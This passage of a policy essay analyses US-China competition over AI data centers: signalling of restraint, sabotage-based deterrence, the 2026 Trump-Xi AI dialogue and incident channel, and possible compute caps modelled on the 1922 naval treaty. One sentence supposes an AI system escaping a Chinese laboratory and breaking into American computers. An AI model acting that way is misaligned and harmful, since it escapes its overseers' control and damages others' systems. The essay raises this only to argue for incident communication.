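So a buildout that proves a state is determined to lead gives no assurance about how it would use the lead. It might even make a rival more suspicious. If B sees A accept a net cost of 60 to get ahead, B can infer that A values leading at more than 60, which in this example is true only of the aggressive type. A real government, though, could value the lead for harmless reasons, such as economic growth or fear of what its rival would do with it. Expected profits make a buildout both less convincing and less alarming, because a company with no interest in dominating anyone would build the same data centers.

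Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties that would affect almost any signal of restraint. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a signal sent today shows a rival how the United States behaves while other countries can still resist it, which may be a poor guide to how it would behave when they can't. The second is that a fixed penalty hurts less as a country's economy grows. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a fine of $1 trillion would hurt about as much as $100 billion does now.

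The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change when a new president takes office, and holding the power might also change them. No official has ever held a power like this, so a rival may assume the worst.

Public promises are a weak solution because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Patell and Guest see more potential in reducible costs. The United States could, for example, place assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept its commitment. But the assets would have to be worth more than an aggressive government expected to gain by breaking its word, and such an arrangement has little precedent.

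They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure of the danger. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that an American government would abuse it. Modest reassurance could then be enough to make war look like the worse option. But a buildout gives the rival less reason to doubt that the United States will get the advantage. Suppose the rival sees a 30 percent chance that the advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40 percent chance that it would abuse it. The combined chance of abuse is 6 percent. If new data centers raise the 50 percent to 90 percent, the combined chance rises to almost 11 percent, even though the rival thinks no worse of American intentions.

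### Visible sites as targets

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes that states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals would try to disable the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks. If those failed, the rivals could attack the data centers or the power plants that supplied them. The paper recommends building large data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

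Many of the features that make a large data center a visible signal also make it a target. A rival can find it in satellite images, and the owner can't move it. Transformers and generators are in short supply, so repairs could be slow. A builder could protect its chips by spreading them over many small or hidden sites, but a rival would then see less of the investment.

The threat of sabotage is much less useful if the attacker can't tell when a dangerous model is in training. It could attack too early and risk war with a nuclear power over a data center that was only running chatbots, or attack too late, after the company had copied the finished model elsewhere. Even if the attack destroyed one campus, the engineers could continue their work at the company's other sites. The attacker would also risk attacks on its own data centers.

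Supporters can answer that covert sabotage carries less risk than bombing, and that an attacker could repeat it whenever a project recovered. But a secret attack that looks like an ordinary fault does little to deter anyone. These difficulties are a reason not to rely on sabotage to keep the peace, though a frightened government might try it anyway. Patell and Guest note that researchers differ widely on how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely and Burdette and colleagues (2025) among those who think it least likely.

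The 2026 war with Iran showed that data centers are easy to hit. In March, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Iran later threatened the Stargate campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. But Iran was retaliating against nearby sites in a war that had already begun, and it wasn't trying to stop an American company from training a new model. The attacks are therefore poor evidence that China would attack a data center in Texas.

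### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China began talking about AI in 2026 without either one slowing its buildout. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May. Talks planned for September were to be the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

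Trump ruled out limits before Xi reached the White House on September 24. He wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi sounded more open to boundaries and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing misuse, but not a slower pace.

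The two governments then announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes these terms from the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives almost the same ones. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence".

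Treasury Secretary Bessent described the dialogue in more detail on November 10. The two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Another account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), reports that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

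The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterward that they had agreed at least "minimum guardrails" would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation. The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails. It reports Xi's call for closer coordination against safety risks but no reply from Trump on AI.

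Bessent added the next day that humans should be involved in any major military action. He presented this as a firm agreement and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

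| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Agreed, but undefined | Not mentioned |
| Human control (November) | Agreed for major military action | Xi called for it in general |
| Limits on chips, training or data centers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The only limits on computing power that November were those Washington imposed on China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. On the day of the meeting, Texas approved the gas plant for OpenAI's site in Shackelford County. Huawei was preparing to open its fourth AI building at Horinger in December.

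Two countries can evidently build at full speed and still talk, but the United States and China have talked about measures that don't require either to slow down. A state would want to hear about a dangerous malfunction whether or not it was resolved to race, so agreeing to an incident channel reveals little about its resolve. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

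There is only weak evidence that a buildout makes a rival settle. China has made no visible concession on the pace of AI, and forecasts for its own buildout rose in July. A simpler explanation for the talks is the risk of the technology itself, since AI executives and some American officials had been warning that it could threaten humanity. Neither side has offered to slow down, so there is no evidence on whether the other would disbelieve such a promise.

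The channel could reduce the fear of attack. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into American computers, Washington might mistake it for a deliberate attack unless Beijing could quickly explain. Patell and Guest also argue that regular diplomacy lets a state check whether its rival believes its assurances, and renew them when governments change. They consider private assurances too easy to give to be convincing by themselves, but useful preparation for commitments that require greater sacrifice. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

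### Computing power as something to trade or cap

Governments have traded away an expensive buildup before. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers if Britain and Japan made cuts too. In 1922 the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy that stopped most construction of such ships for ten years and fixed the tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3.

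Half of the American ships on Hughes's list were still under construction. Congress was reluctant to pay to finish them, but Britain and Japan knew that the United States could afford to outbuild them if it chose. The unfinished program was therefore valuable in the negotiations, and the United States would lose fairly little by giving it up.

Unfinished data centers might serve the same purpose. Most of Stargate's planned capacity doesn't exist yet, and giving up a cleared field in Ohio would cost far less than closing the campus at Abilene. But companies announce many projects they never build, and a government could add these to its list before a negotiation to make its offer look larger. A rival would probably count only sites where construction was well advanced.

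The distinction between finished and unfinished ships also caused trouble in 1921. Japan insisted that its new battleship *Mutsu* was complete and refused to scrap it. To keep the balance, the other powers let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. A proposal to cap data centers at their current level could similarly set off a rush to finish those under construction before the cap took effect.

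The United States and China would find it harder to agree on a ratio of AI chips than the naval powers did on a ratio of tonnage in 1922. Japan accepted 60 percent of the American tonnage, and many of its naval officers resented it. By CSIS estimates, China had about 32 percent as many AI chips as the United States at the end of 2025, and its chips were weaker on average. A freeze at that level would leave China with roughly half the share that Japan got. An equal cap would require the United States to give up most of its advantage, which Trump has refused to consider.

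Data centers also differ from warships in who owns them. Hughes could offer to scrap warships because the American government owned them and they earned nothing. Private companies own most American data centers, and customers use them every day. If the government ordered them closed, it would face lawsuits and demands for compensation, and the companies would still owe their suppliers. Beijing could more easily restrain the state firms that would run its planned network.

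A government could avoid much of that cost by limiting how companies use their chips instead of how many they have. The 1922 treaty similarly let the United States turn two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Chips are far easier to convert, since a company can switch them from training to serving customers, but it can also switch them back.

| What an agreement could cap | How the other side could check | Cost to the owner |
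|---|---|---|
| New data centers | Satellite images and permits | Growth that investors expect |
| Chips in use | Sales records and inspections | Revenue from customers, if the cap is below current levels |
| Largest training runs | Records or devices inside data centers | Fairly small if the chips can serve customers |

A cap on training runs would slow frontier development most directly, but it is also the hardest cap to check. Each government would have to let the other see inside its most valuable companies, or trust devices to do the checking. A ban on new data centers is easy to monitor, but companies could still train better models in existing ones. The ban would also stop construction of data centers meant to serve hospitals or phone customers, which matters especially to China. A cap on training runs would interfere less with those uses.

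Any cap would also need regular revision. After 1922 the naval powers competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. AI companies could get around a cap even more easily, because better software lets them train stronger models on the same chips. A complete halt to new chips would restrict them more, since chips become outdated much faster than battleships did.

Washington could also let China buy better chips in exchange for limits on training, perhaps on condition that inspectors could see how the buyers used them. This offer may be worth less than it once was. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under license, because it wanted to develop its own. Chinese officials still object strongly to the export controls, so lifting them would have some value. But more chips would also make it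 easier for China to resume racing if the agreement broke down.
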